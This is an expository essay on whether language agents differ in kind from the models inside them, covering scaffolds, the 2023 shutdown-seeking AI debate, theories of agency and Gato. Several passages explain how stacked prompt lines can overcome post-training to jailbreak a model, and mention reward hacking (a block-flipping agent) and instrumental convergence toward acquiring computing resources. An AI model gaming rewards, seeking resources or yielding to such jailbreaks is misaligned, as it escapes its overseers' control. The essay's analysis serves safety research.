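# Are language-model agents different in kind from the models inside them? Agency and safety

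## What a language agent is made of, and five ways it could differ from its model

A language agent is a language model placed inside software that gives it a goal, lets it use tools, and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. The best-known examples are programs that write and test code on a user's computer. The model inside such a program may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, which raises the question of whether the agent is a different kind of thing from the model or the same thing with software added. In a 2023 dispute over this question, one side credited all of an agent's agency to the model, while the other stressed the architecture around it. The answer matters for safety because a developer who has tested only the model needs to know how far the results hold for the agent.

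### The model

Current language models are transformers, a neural network design that turns a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into a probability for each possible next token. The network first converts each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, using weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves, and another step transforms each list separately. The network then uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities.

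Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Given a context $c$, meaning all the tokens supplied so far, the network yields $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a distribution over the next token. Ordinary software draws a token from it, appends the token to the context and runs the network again. A whole reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_k$ therefore has the probability

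$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

So even plain text generation involves a small loop outside the network.

A base model is a transformer that developers have trained only on prediction. They show it a very large body of data and adjust $\theta$ step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues the text it is given. Given "Book me a train to London", it may well produce a second customer's request or a forum reply complaining about fares, because such sentences follow one another in its data.

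Post-training adjusts the same parameters further. Developers may train on worked examples of good replies, on human preferences between replies, or by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the leading preference methods, in their standard forms, usually compare two text outputs for a single short input, and differ mainly in whether people or AI systems rate the outputs. After such training, the model tends to answer the request for a train. Post-training can also teach a model to use a particular format. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format in which special markers separate instructions, the user's text, the model's reasoning and tool results, and warns in its guide to the format that the models will not work correctly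 without it.

Papers on agents often use "base model" for whatever network the agent calls, even one that has been through all of this training. "Underlying model" is the safer term because it applies whatever the network's training.

### Nothing carries over between calls

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) highlights two properties of these models. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same context can lead to different outputs. The parameters stay fixed during use, so one conversation does not change the network used in the next.

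The same holds between messages in a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a programming interface that is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. That history may include replies that the developer wrote and the model never produced. The network has no record of its own to check them against, so it continues from whatever history it receives.

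Two apparent exceptions leave the parameters unchanged. Anthropic has a test version of a service that keeps the conversation on its servers, so each new request carries only the new messages. The server then supplies the history instead of the developer's program. Providers also store the results of intermediate computations for text the network has already processed, to avoid repeating the work. The stored numbers are the same ones the network would compute again from that text.

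In a given call, the model can therefore use only its parameters and the contents of its context window, which is the limited amount of text or other tokens it can take into account at once. The limit covers both input and output.

### Building an agent around one fixed model

A user might ask a model to get them from Leeds to London on a Friday morning. Developers have already post-trained this model to answer requests, and its parameters no longer change. On its own, the model can write a useful paragraph about trains, but it can't book a ticket.

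The missing parts come from a scaffold (also called a "harness" or "wrapper"), the software around a model that builds its inputs, runs its tool calls and calls it again in a loop. The scaffold writes the goal and standing instructions into the prompt. It also lists the name and arguments of each tool, which is a piece of ordinary code, such as a function that queries a railway's website. To use a tool, the model emits text in a prescribed format that names the function and fills in the arguments. A program then has to recognise that text and run the function, because the model cannot run it. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling*, for example, a toy horoscope function sits in the developer's own program and runs there after the model's output names it.

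Two more ingredients are also text. The scaffold can use retrieval, which finds stored text that resembles the current query and places it in the context window. In this example, it fetches a line from the user's employer's travel policy. The scaffold can also keep a persistent memory, which the agent itself reads and writes and which lasts beyond a single session. Here, the memory is one file of notes.

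At the first call, the model receives something like this (the example is invented):

> You book rail tickets. You can use search_trains(from, to, date, arrive_by), buy_ticket(train, fare) and write_note(text). To use one, write its name and arguments, then stop. Notes from earlier sessions: prefers a window seat, has no railcard. From the employer's travel policy: fares above £60 need a manager's approval. Task: get me from Leeds to London on Friday 6 November, arriving by noon, as cheaply as possible.

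Suppose the model's output is a line that names search_trains and fills in the details. The scaffold stops the generation, runs the search and appends both the line and the result. At the second call the model receives every word of the passage above, followed by this:

> search_trains(Leeds, London, 6 November, 12:00). Result: 07:15, arrives 09:30, £68; 08:45, arrives 11:00, £41.

A likely continuation is now a request to buy the £41 ticket. The scaffold buys it and appends the confirmation, and the third call produces a message to the user with no tool request, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. At the second call, the model has its earlier search request only as text in its input, not as a memory, and the input would be identical if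 a programmer had typed that line by hand.

Since the text grows at every step, a long task can fill the context window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the input with a shorter list of items that represents it. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) likewise checks after each tool result whether the text has passed a threshold. Compaction can lose information. If the shortened version left out the line about fares above £60, later calls would not include it unless another part of the scaffold put it back.

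The notes file works across sessions. Before finishing, the model may emit a write_note request recording that the user was content with the 08:45, and the software adds that sentence to the file. When a new session starts a month later with an empty window, the scaffold copies the file in. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model has to request the notes itself. Its instructions are to check a memory directory before responding, write down feedback in general form, and update old files instead of duplicating them. In both set-ups, the model's parameters stay the same. Gunsilius and colleagues treat stored notes as part of an agent's starting input because the notes sit outside the model and affect a run only by re-entering its context.

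The scaffold can also contain code that enforces limits on the agent, which matters for safety and is easy to confuse with an instruction. The £60 rule in the example is only text, so it may change what the model produces but can't prevent a purchase at £68. Code in the scaffold could block any purchase above £60 until a manager clicks "approve", whatever the model outputs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes "operational knowledge", which the model can read, from a "permission model", which the software enforces. It adds a third control, sandboxing, that limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

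A language agent is a language model together with a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Gunsilius and colleagues use "agent" only for systems in which the model's outputs determine which actions happen and in what order. A program can call a model several times without being an agent in this sense. For example, they would call it a workflow if a programmer had fixed the steps in advance (search, pick the cheapest, buy) and used the model only to phrase the confirmation.

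The whole arrangement fits into one line of mathematics. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what has been observed so far. Let $h$ be everything that has happened up to some step, including the goal, the tool results and the stored notes. The scaffold builds a context $f(h)$ from it, the model produces a text $y$, and the scaffold reads an action $g(y)$ out of that text. The agent's policy is

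$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{y\,:\,g(y)=a} p_\theta(y \mid f(h)).$$

The model appears on the right side of the formula as $p_\theta$, and a different scaffold means a different $f$ or $g$, so two agents with identical parameters can have different policies. The formula doesn't show how much the policies differ in practice, or whether such a difference counts as a difference in kind.

### Five senses of "different in kind"

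"Different in kind" has at least five meanings here, so descriptions of agents that sound opposed can both be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a harness as the infrastructure that turns a model from a "stateless text-completion engine" into a "stateful, goal-directed agent", which sounds like a change of kind. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) says of the agents it studies that "the agent is not a new language model".

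One possible difference is in architecture and weights. Building a scaffold around the train-booking model doesn't change the network's layers or its weights $\theta$. The agent does have parts that the network lacks (a parser, a loop and a file), but that is true by definition. The open question is whether those parts only pass information to and from the network, or whether some of them belong to the agent's mind, so to speak, because they hold its beliefs and plans, for example. Gertler and colleagues define the scaffold to exclude the model's weights, its training data and the outside environment.

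An agent could also differ from its model in training objective and data. But adding a scaffold involves no training, so the booking agent and the model inside it share one training history. The contrast can arise between a model that developers trained on text and conversation and another that they trained further on tasks with tools, rewarding completed work. Gertler and colleagues admit that their boundary blurs here, because developers post-train models with particular harnesses. That training may have moved part of what the scaffold used to contribute into the parameters.

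An agent could also differ from its model in what it can compute or achieve. One run of the network passes through a fixed series of layers. A loop feeds the results of one run into the next for as long as the scaffold permits, and an external file can hold more than any context window, so in principle the agent can carry out longer computations than a single call can. Being able to buy a ticket is a different kind of gain, because it requires a connection to the railway's website, which no amount of computation can replace. How much more capable the agent looks depends on the comparison. It looks far more capable than a model giving a single reply. But a user with only the chat window could do the scaffold's job by typing the model's search into the website and pasting the result back, and would still get the ticket. Compared with a model that has a patient human assistant, the agent may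 look mostly faster and cheaper.

Agency is harder, because people mean several things by it. Gunsilius and colleagues cite the classical AI definition of an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it. The booking system easily meets this definition, but the model alone meets it only if producing text for a reader counts as intervening. Gertler and colleagues hold that a model by itself is not an agent, because it cannot implement a persistent loop of interaction without at least memory and tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count a system as having a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to behave. Their test can apply to the model as well as to the agent, and it doesn't identify which component produces the behaviour. In the booking example, the goal is a sentence in the prompt, the tendency to act on such sentences lies in the parameters,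 and the persistence comes from the loop. Where the agency is located depends on which of these counts as agency.

Finally, safety transfer is the degree to which safety results measured on the model alone also hold for the agent built on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption that a model's answers about described situations carry over to its behaviour in real ones when it has a scaffold "scaffold-generalization". They list four ways the two situations could differ: the inputs, the available outputs, the continuing interaction with an environment, and the internal processing. For example, a tester can ask the model in one short question whether it would buy a ticket above the limit, and get a short answer. The agent faces the same choice in the middle of a long input, where the limit may be many lines back and it can call a working purchase function.

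Lee and colleagues turn safety transfer into a quantity. They put the same harmful requests to a model with and without a scaffold and take the attack success rate, the share of requests that yield a harmful answer, in each condition:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{agent}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{model}}.$$

A positive value means that the scaffold made harmful answers more frequent. A value of zero does not show that the agent and the model respond to each request in the same way, because the agent could refuse some requests that the model answers and answer as many that the model refuses. This type of measure also does not capture harms that only an agent can cause, such as spending the user's money on the wrong train.

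An agent may differ from its model in some of the five senses and not in others, and few inferences from one sense to another are safe. The two can share the same weights and still differ in safety, as the formula for $\pi$ allows. A system can also become much more capable without gaining any agency. A calculator, for example, makes a model much better at arithmetic but gives it no goals. And even if only the looped system is an agent, it could still refuse exactly the same requests as the model.

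## The 2023 dispute over where a language agent's agency comes from

The dispute began with a proposal about a different problem, how to ensure that people can switch off an advanced AI system. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a draft paper posted on the web forum LessWrong by the end of May 2023, Goldstein and Robinson suggested building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. The developer would place an obstacle between the system and its off-switch, and remove it once the system had done some useful work. In one example, the shutdown button sits in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the system ever learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off without harming anyone.

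Part of Goldstein and Robinson's case concerns how developers give a system a goal. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to write a reward function, the formula that scores behaviour, and it is easy to get wrong. They give the example of a system that was meant to stack Lego blocks and was rewarded according to the height of the second block's underside. The system learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. They argue that being shut down is a much easier goal to specify than something like human flourishing.

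### The exchange

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI and one of the critics in the comments, asked what shutting down could even mean for AutoGPT, a hobbyist program that repeatedly called a language model to pursue a goal. Simon Goldstein replied that AutoGPT supported his side. In other work he had argued that "language agents" of this type are much safer than systems like Gato, a DeepMind model that plays games, controls a robot arm and writes text. He thought the Stanford generative agents, simulated characters run by a language model, were an even better example than AutoGPT. His reason was that such agents pursue a goal without having been trained on a reward function. Their goal is written in English, so a developer could simply write that the goal is to be shut down.

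Gwern answered that language agents cannot be much safer than Gato because they are "the same thing". He wrote that both are transformers that learned to predict records of behaviour. He gave the example of a recipe posted online, in which the cook describes the steps they took, what they saw along the way and the dish they enjoyed at the end. These correspond to the actions, observations and reward in a recorded episode of reinforcement learning. A network that learns to continue such texts learns to imitate people pursuing goals, and he thought it made no difference that the reward came in words instead of numbers.

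A third commenter agreed and concluded that the model in a language agent is "where all the agency would come from", so the software around it could hardly remove that agency.

The reply was presumably by Goldstein's co-author, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, since its writer called the thesis of Goldstein's safety paper "our thesis". The writer argued that a language agent wraps a GPT (OpenAI's family of language models) in an architecture that resembles everyday psychology, which stores beliefs and desires in natural language and uses the GPT to interpret the surroundings and plan actions. The writer considered the likeness between a GPT and Gato irrelevant because the architecture around the GPT is what matters. The third commenter called this false and insisted that the GPT itself is what matters.

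Some of the dispute arose because Goldstein and Gwern were comparing different things with Gato. Goldstein had compared the whole agent, whereas Gwern compared the network inside it. The network could be just like Gato and the agent could still be safer. The third commenter's disagreement is the substantive one, because it concerns whether the parts around the network affect safety.

Everyone on the architecture side still treated the model as a major component. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a post that also discusses AutoGPT, describes the language model as the central "cognitive engine" of such a system. It also predicts that scripts and tools wrapped around models will effectively make them more intelligent. Both views are compatible with the third commenter's view that the model is the only part worth worrying about.

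### The model-first argument, step by step

Neither Gwern nor the third commenter wrote out a formal argument. Put together, their comments suggest this one:

1. The model inside a language agent is the same kind of system as Gato, a transformer trained to predict recorded behaviour.
2. Post-training does not change this, because it only shifts how likely the model is to produce behaviours it has already learned.
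3. The other parts of the agent, such as retrieval, only supply context, which the model could equally have received in a longer prompt.
4. So all of the agent's agency comes from a model of the same kind as Gato.
5. If two systems get their agency from the same kind of source, neither can be much safer than the other.
6. So language agents cannot be much safer than Gato.

The conclusion requires the fifth step, which nobody in the thread stated. The first three steps are empirically testable, as is Goldstein's opposing claim that storing goals as text makes an agent safer.

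Gwern supported the likeness between a GPT and Gato with an experiment. In January 2020, he and Shawn Presser trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play chess by conditioning on reward. The usual method is to label each game in the training data with its result, so that the model learns $p(a \mid s, R)$, the probability of a move $a$ given the position $s$ and the result $R$. The user then sets $R$ to "win", and the model produces moves of the kind that appeared in won games. Gwern concluded that the difference between a language GPT and a reinforcement-learning GPT lies in the data, not in the architecture.

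However, two networks with identical architectures would not be equally safe to put in charge of a credit card if one was trained on the transcripts of a helpful booking service and the other on the transcripts of a fraud ring. He also wrote that, given enough scaling, Gato could "in principle" do everything GPT-3.5 does. That claim is about what an architecture could learn, but the safety of a particular system depends on what it has actually learned.

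In an aside, he said he saw no real distinction between retrieval and other forms of memory, such as a very large context window, and doubted that the generative agents' dialogues would have overflowed GPT-4's 32,000-token window. One reading of this claim is true by definition, since retrieved text can affect a language model of this type only by entering its context. A stronger reading is that an agent with retrieval would behave just as it would with its entire record in the window. That could be false, because retrieval leaves out some passages, which may affect what the agent does. A researcher could test it by running the same model both ways.

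*guardian angel*, a later page on Gwern's website about AI assistants that each serve a single user, puts more emphasis on the limits of context. It lists context windows and frozen weights among the reasons prompting alone will not produce a useful assistant of this kind. This is consistent with treating retrieval and long context as equivalent, since both leave the weights unchanged, but it means that neither can fully replace a model that keeps learning.

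The claim about post-training needs some mathematics. Gwern wrote that training on human preferences, and other training on small samples, only tweaks the model's "Bayesian priors" and creates no new capabilities. Suppose that the original training data came from many kinds of writer, and that the model in effect guesses which kind, $z$, it is now continuing. Its probability for an action $a$ after a history $h$ is then a weighted mixture:

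$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, z), \qquad p(z \mid h) \propto p(z)\, p(h \mid z).$$

On this view, post-training changes the prior weights $p(z)$ so that a helpful assistant is more likely from the start, but it doesn't change each writer's behaviour, $p(a \mid h, z)$.

Gwern thought this explained why jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its training discourages, would be hard to eliminate. To illustrate with the formula, suppose training has cut the odds of a malicious character to 1 in 10,000, and each line of a carefully written prompt is ten times more likely to occur with that character than without it. After four such lines, the odds are even, and enough lines like these would overcome any prior above zero. The claim would fail if post-trained models could do things that no prompt can get out of the base model. It also covered only small-sample training,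 so it leaves open what happens when developers train a model at length on agent tasks.

Goldstein claims that a developer who writes no reward function cannot make the Lego designers' mistake. That is true, but Gwern noted that OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5, the model inside the generative agents, on human preferences. The agents' builders therefore inherited the effects of a reward function they had not written. Goldstein also claims that people can read and edit a goal written in English. This helps only if the agent's behaviour follows the written goal, which an experimenter can check by changing the goal and watching what the agent does.

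The claim is also narrower than "much safer" suggests. In another discussion, a co-author of the safety paper said that some ways of setting up a language agent are safer, but granted that others may be no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A single dangerous language agent would therefore not refute the claim.

### What supplies a capacity and what sets its goal

Even if the first three steps are all true, the conclusion does not follow, because a system can get a capacity from one part and the purpose of that capacity from another. A van gets all its power from its engine, but where it goes depends on the steering, and two vans with the same engine are not equally safe if one has no brakes.

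In the ticket-booking agent, the skill is in the model's parameters, the destination is in the prompt, and the spending limit may be in ordinary code. So even if the fourth step is true and all of the agent's skill at pursuing goals comes from the network, its goals and limits can come from elsewhere.

An experimenter can separate these contributions by changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed. In the formula for the agent's policy given earlier, changing the model changes $p_\theta$, and changing the scaffold changes $f$, which builds the context, or $g$, which turns text into actions.

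Swaps are less useful for the question of where an agent's capability "comes from". Suppose that an experimenter tries two models in two set-ups and records the percentage of booking tasks each combination completes. These figures are invented:

| | Loop with tools | Single reply, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 80 | 0 |
| Weak model | 5 | 0 |

Replacing the weak model with the capable one adds 75 points when the loop is in place, and adding the loop to the capable model adds 80. These contributions sum to 155 points, but the total is only 80, so they can't be shares of it. One reader of this table can conclude that nearly everything comes from the model, and another that everything comes from the scaffold. Dividing the credit makes sense only when the effects add up, meaning that a better model would help by the same amount with or without the loop. Here it adds 75 points with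 the loop and none without it.

Swaps are more informative when the question is narrower. Suppose the scaffold stays the same and the model changes. If the new agent can't complete a booking, the old model was necessary for that capacity. This is a weaker conclusion than the third commenter's, because deleting the code that runs the searches would also stop the bookings. If the new agent still looks for the cheapest train to London, the destination did not depend on anything peculiar to the first model. But both models may have learned to follow written instructions, so this result would not show that the text works without training. If one model asks for approval before spending £68 while the other buys the ticket without asking, that difference in safety comes from the model.

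The scaffold can also change while the model stays the same. Replacing "London" with "Glasgow" in the prompt would presumably produce a ticket to Glasgow, so the text sets this part of the goal. Adding code that blocks purchases above £60 would stop the expensive purchases without changing the weights. The agents with and without this limit share the same model, yet one is safer, which is enough to refute the fifth step as a general rule. Showing that an agent's agency comes from a certain kind of model therefore does not settle how safe the agent is.

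Blocking purchases in code does not show that Goldstein was right, because his claim was about goals and beliefs that the agent stores as text. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare a scaffold that stores goals and beliefs this way with one that does not, keeping the model, tools and permissions the same. Less harm with the first scaffold would support the claim if the result held across several models. The comparison in the thread could not provide this evidence because the generative agents and Gato differ in both model and scaffold, and either could explain a difference in safety.

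The model-first side has a better argument than the one in the thread. A sentence in a prompt sets an agent's goal only because the model tends to act on such sentences. A post-trained model may refuse to pay with a stolen card even if told to, so its training limits the goals that text can give it. Training might also leave a model with a harmful tendency that appears whatever the prompt. If an agent kept making unauthorised purchases under every scaffold that permitted them, rewriting its goal would not help, and the developer would have to change the model or take away its access to payments. Making this argument means giving up the claim that agents of the same kind are equally safe. Its conclusion is that a scaffold made of text can't be relied on to remove dangerous tendencies from the model, which is plausible and can be tested with the second swap.

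### One agent under six accounts of agency

The phrase "where all the agency would come from" also presupposes a clear definition of agency. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what agency is, and they locate it in different parts of the same machine. The booking agent is a convenient test case because its model never changes during use, and the rest of it is a loop with tools and a file of notes.

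#### Beliefs and desires

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson defended the traditional philosophical view that an agent acts when a belief and a desire both cause its behaviour and make sense of it. Goldstein's side relied on a view of this type. In the booking agent, the sentence about reaching London cheaply would be the desire, the search result showing a £41 fare would be the belief, and together they would explain the purchase. On this view the agent is the whole system, because the desire is in the prompt and the reasoning that connects it to a purchase happens in the model.

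A critic can reply that a sentence in a file isn't a desire, because it has an effect only when something reads it and acts on it, and in a language agent the model does both.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a way to answer the critic in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argue that the entries count as his beliefs because of how he uses them. A scaffold that copies the notes into every new session resembles Otto's habit fairly closely. The resemblance is weaker if the model has to request its notes and may fail to.

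Even so, most of what the booking agent would need to believe is in the model's parameters rather than in any file, and nobody can simply read it there. This includes the facts that Leeds and London are cities and that people usually dislike arriving late. Someone who opened the agent's notes to check its mind would see only a small part of it. So a belief-desire account supports the architecture side on where goals can be stored, but it doesn't make the model a mere interpreter of the agent's beliefs.

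#### Thresholds

Other accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to increase it: the ability to reach a goal without being told how, direct effects on the world without a person in between, behaviour that looks directed at an objective, and planning over long periods. A threshold account adds a cut-off, above which a system has enough of these characteristics to count as an agent.

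The model alone already has three of these properties to some degree. It can work out how to reach a stated aim, its replies tend to serve the aim in the prompt, and it can write an itinerary. It has almost no direct effect, because a person has to act on what it writes. Adding the loop and the purchase tool lets the system act directly, and the notes let a plan last longer. The scaffold may therefore push the system's score past the threshold, even though the model accounts for most of that score. If a manager had to approve every purchase, the score would fall again.

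On this account, the difference between a model and an agent need not be deep, since where to draw the line is largely a matter of convention. The third commenter could argue from this that if only a short script separates the two, a model that would be dangerous when run in a loop is already hazardous to release. Somebody will write the script, as a hobbyist did with AutoGPT. But this argument is about releasing a model to everyone, and it leaves open whether a particular agent with tight limits is safe.

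#### Closed loops

Gertler and colleagues hold that a model by itself is not an agent because it cannot sustain a loop of interaction. Their view belongs to another family of accounts, in which an agent acts, observes the effect, and acts again based on what it observed. The booking agent does this when it searches, gets the fares and buys the cheaper ticket, but a single call to the model does not. On these accounts, the agency is in the loop, so the same network is part of an agent only while the scaffold is running.

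But a thermostat also closes a loop. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test, on which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test, because if it were wired to a cooler by mistake, it would keep the cooler running as the room got colder. The booking agent would probably do better. If the railway changed its purchase tool so that it only reserved a seat, and said so in the tool's description, a good model would look for a way to pay.

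That adjustment depends on both the scaffold, which delivers the new description, and the trained network, which works out what to do about it. A stricter loop account therefore attributes to the model much of the agency that a simpler one attributed to the loop. It also can't easily exclude ordinary chat, because a user who types in the fares and reports what happened completes the loop by hand. A defender of the account should probably accept that the model and the user together make up an agent of sorts.

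#### Autonomy in the biological sense

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. In *Transforming Agency* (2024) they apply conditions from embodied theories of mind, which start from living organisms. An autonomous agent must produce itself through its own activity, as an organism does by maintaining its body. It must generate its own norms, by which things can go well or badly. It must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They describe ChatGPT as something like a library that talks, able to take part in tasks whose purposes come from people.

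A scaffold helps meet only the last condition. A developer could schedule the booking agent to run each morning and look for cheap fares without being asked. The agent would still do nothing to maintain itself, and a late arrival would be a failure for the traveller, not the agent. On this account, the agency in the system belongs to the people who use it, and neither side of the 2023 dispute has found agency in the machine.

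Self-maintenance may be how agency happened to arise in animals rather than a requirement for agency. Even if it is a requirement, a system can do harm in pursuit of a goal that somebody else gave it. Goldstein and Robinson rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which a highly capable planner with almost any final goal would find it useful to acquire resources such as computing power. That reasoning does not require the goal to be the system's own. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions may matter a good deal for whether a machine could have interests or be responsible for what it does, but they give developers little reason to worry less about safety.

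#### Simulators and characters

The writer known as janus gave a different account in *Simulators* (2022), comparing a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics. The laws have no aims themselves, but they govern how things develop, and those things may include agents. On this view, the model is a simulator of the characters in its text. The booking agent's agency would belong to one such character, a rail-booking assistant that exists only as long as the text continues.

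The way base models learn gives this some support. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where the text $x$ is already fixed. A guess about one token does nothing to change the next one in the data, so training does not reward a model for steering a text towards an outcome. A character in the text can still behave like someone with a plan, because the data contain many such people.

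Gwern was close to the simulator view in the thread when he described the generative agents as role-play that a suitable prompt could get from either system. But this view does not clearly favour the model-first side. It holds that the model supplies the capacity, while the text strongly influences whose goals that capacity serves. If one model can produce both a careful clerk and a con artist, which of them handles the traveller's money depends on the context, and the scaffold supplies much of that context.

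Post-training weakens the simulator view. Developers push a model towards one default assistant, so the difference between the simulator and its usual character matters less. Reinforcement learning also replaces the loss above with a different objective, the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)]$ of whole outputs $y$ that the model itself produced. An early token can then be reinforced for what it leads to, so training can favour steering towards high-reward outputs. The simulator view is therefore more attractive for a base model in a loop than for most of the agents people use, whose models have had a good deal of post-training.

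#### Agents without a stable self

Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett accept that scaffolds add memory and tools, but argue that the result still falls short of a normal agent. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), they describe such agents as stateless, random in their outputs, sensitive to wording, and dependent on language for contact with the world. They argue that these features undermine common assumptions about agents, such as that they persist over time and behave consistently. The booking agent has to reconstruct its task from text at every call. Rewording the £60 rule or running the agent again might change what it buys. Its agency is doubtful because it is unclear whether there is one stable thing for the agency to belong to.

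Gwern raised a similar difficulty in his first comment under *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. He asked whether an agent has shut down if nothing is being computed in the network but the AutoGPT program around it is still running. He also asked whether a compressed or retrained copy of the model would still be "itself", and thought such questions had no factual answer.

"Stateless" seems wrong as a description of whole agents. The network keeps nothing between calls, but a system containing it can, just as a computer can store data on a disk even though its arithmetic circuits don't remember past sums. If $s_t$ is the content of the booking agent's notes and transcript at step $t$, then $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$, on what the agent did and on what came back, so the agent has state in the ordinary sense. Perrier and Bennett could answer that stored text is useful only if the model reads it the same way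 each time, which brings the dispute back to consistency.

People can measure consistency. Suppose at each step the agent picks one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two runs that have matched so far will match at the next step with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The chance that they match for 20 steps is $0.82^{20}$, or about 2%. Always choosing the most likely token would remove nearly all of this variation, but the agent would still be sensitive to wording.

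A low figure like that is less damning than it looks, because two runs can take different routes and both end with the £41 ticket, just as a person might book the same train in different ways. A better test is whether the agent keeps the same goal and spending limit when someone rewords its instructions or restarts it from its notes. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring such properties before, during and after deployment, and the results could well differ between two agents built on the same model.

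## Gato and GPT compared part by part

Gwern claims that a GPT is an imitation learner "just like Gato", and DeepMind described how it built Gato in enough detail to check this. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) presents a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a real robot arm, using the same weights for every task.

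### From joint torques to tokens

Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Like GPT models, it is "decoder-only", which means that it computes its output at each position in a sequence from that position and the earlier ones. Its builders kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

Gato's tokens are the less familiar part. Each word or word fragment in a text becomes a number from 0 to 31,999. A button press becomes a whole number below 1,024. For a joint torque (the turning force a robot's motor applies), the software divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number, so a torque of 0.5 becomes token 32,768. The software also cuts each image into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small extra network converts each square into the same kind of list of numbers that the transformer uses for a token.

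A recorded episode of a game or robot task becomes one long sequence of tokens. Each moment consists of observation tokens, a separator and then action tokens. The context window holds 1,024 tokens. Two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels take up 128 tokens, so if each moment of a robot task includes two, the window holds fewer than eight moments, or under half a second at 20 actions per second.

On average, control tasks made up 85.3% of each training batch, images paired with text made up 8%, and MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news articles and code, made up 6.7%. DeepMind recorded the simulated control data from specialist agents as they learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only the episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained result.

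Many of the tasks have the same controls and similar pictures, so the network needs extra input to identify the task. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with a piece of another episode by the same specialist on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, which often shows the finished result and so indicates the goal. In the tests, Gato received the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration by default.

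A program appends the first observation from the game or robot to the demonstration. The network then samples as many action tokens as the task requires, one at a time. The program converts them into a button press or a set of torques, carries out the action and appends the next observation. The booking agent runs in the same loop, with the railway's website in place of the game or robot. DeepMind therefore also ran Gato's network inside software that built its inputs and carried out its outputs, so the fair comparison for the network alone is a GPT without a scaffold.

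### What one set of weights could do

Gato scored above 50% of expert level on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%. The 604 comprise 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or images. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games and more than doubled it on 11 of them. On the real robot, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for a system trained by imitation for this task alone. It was much weaker at conversation, and Reed and colleagues describe its replies as "often superficial or factually incorrect".

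In the thread, Gwern said that Gato was valuable because it showed that one network can learn very different tasks without much interference between them. The Atari results only partly support this. When DeepMind trained the same architecture on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would close the gap, which would mean that the shortfall came from limited capacity.

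Another experiment tested whether learning from text helped the network act. The researchers trained several smaller versions on different data, then gave each a few demonstrations of tasks that were new to all of them. Training only on text and images didn't help with swinging up a pole on a cart, and it made a simulated assembly task harder to learn. It did help with a navigation task, perhaps because that task's pictures look fairly natural. No prior training of any kind helped with the boxing game. So at this scale, training one network on both words and movements didn't mean that skill with one carried over to the other. These versions had only 364 million parameters, though, and more skill might carry over in a larger network.

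### The masked loss

Gato's training objective is the GPT objective with one addition. Let $s_1,\dots,s_L$ be the tokens of a sequence, and let $m_l$ be 1 if token $l$ is text or part of an action and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}).$$

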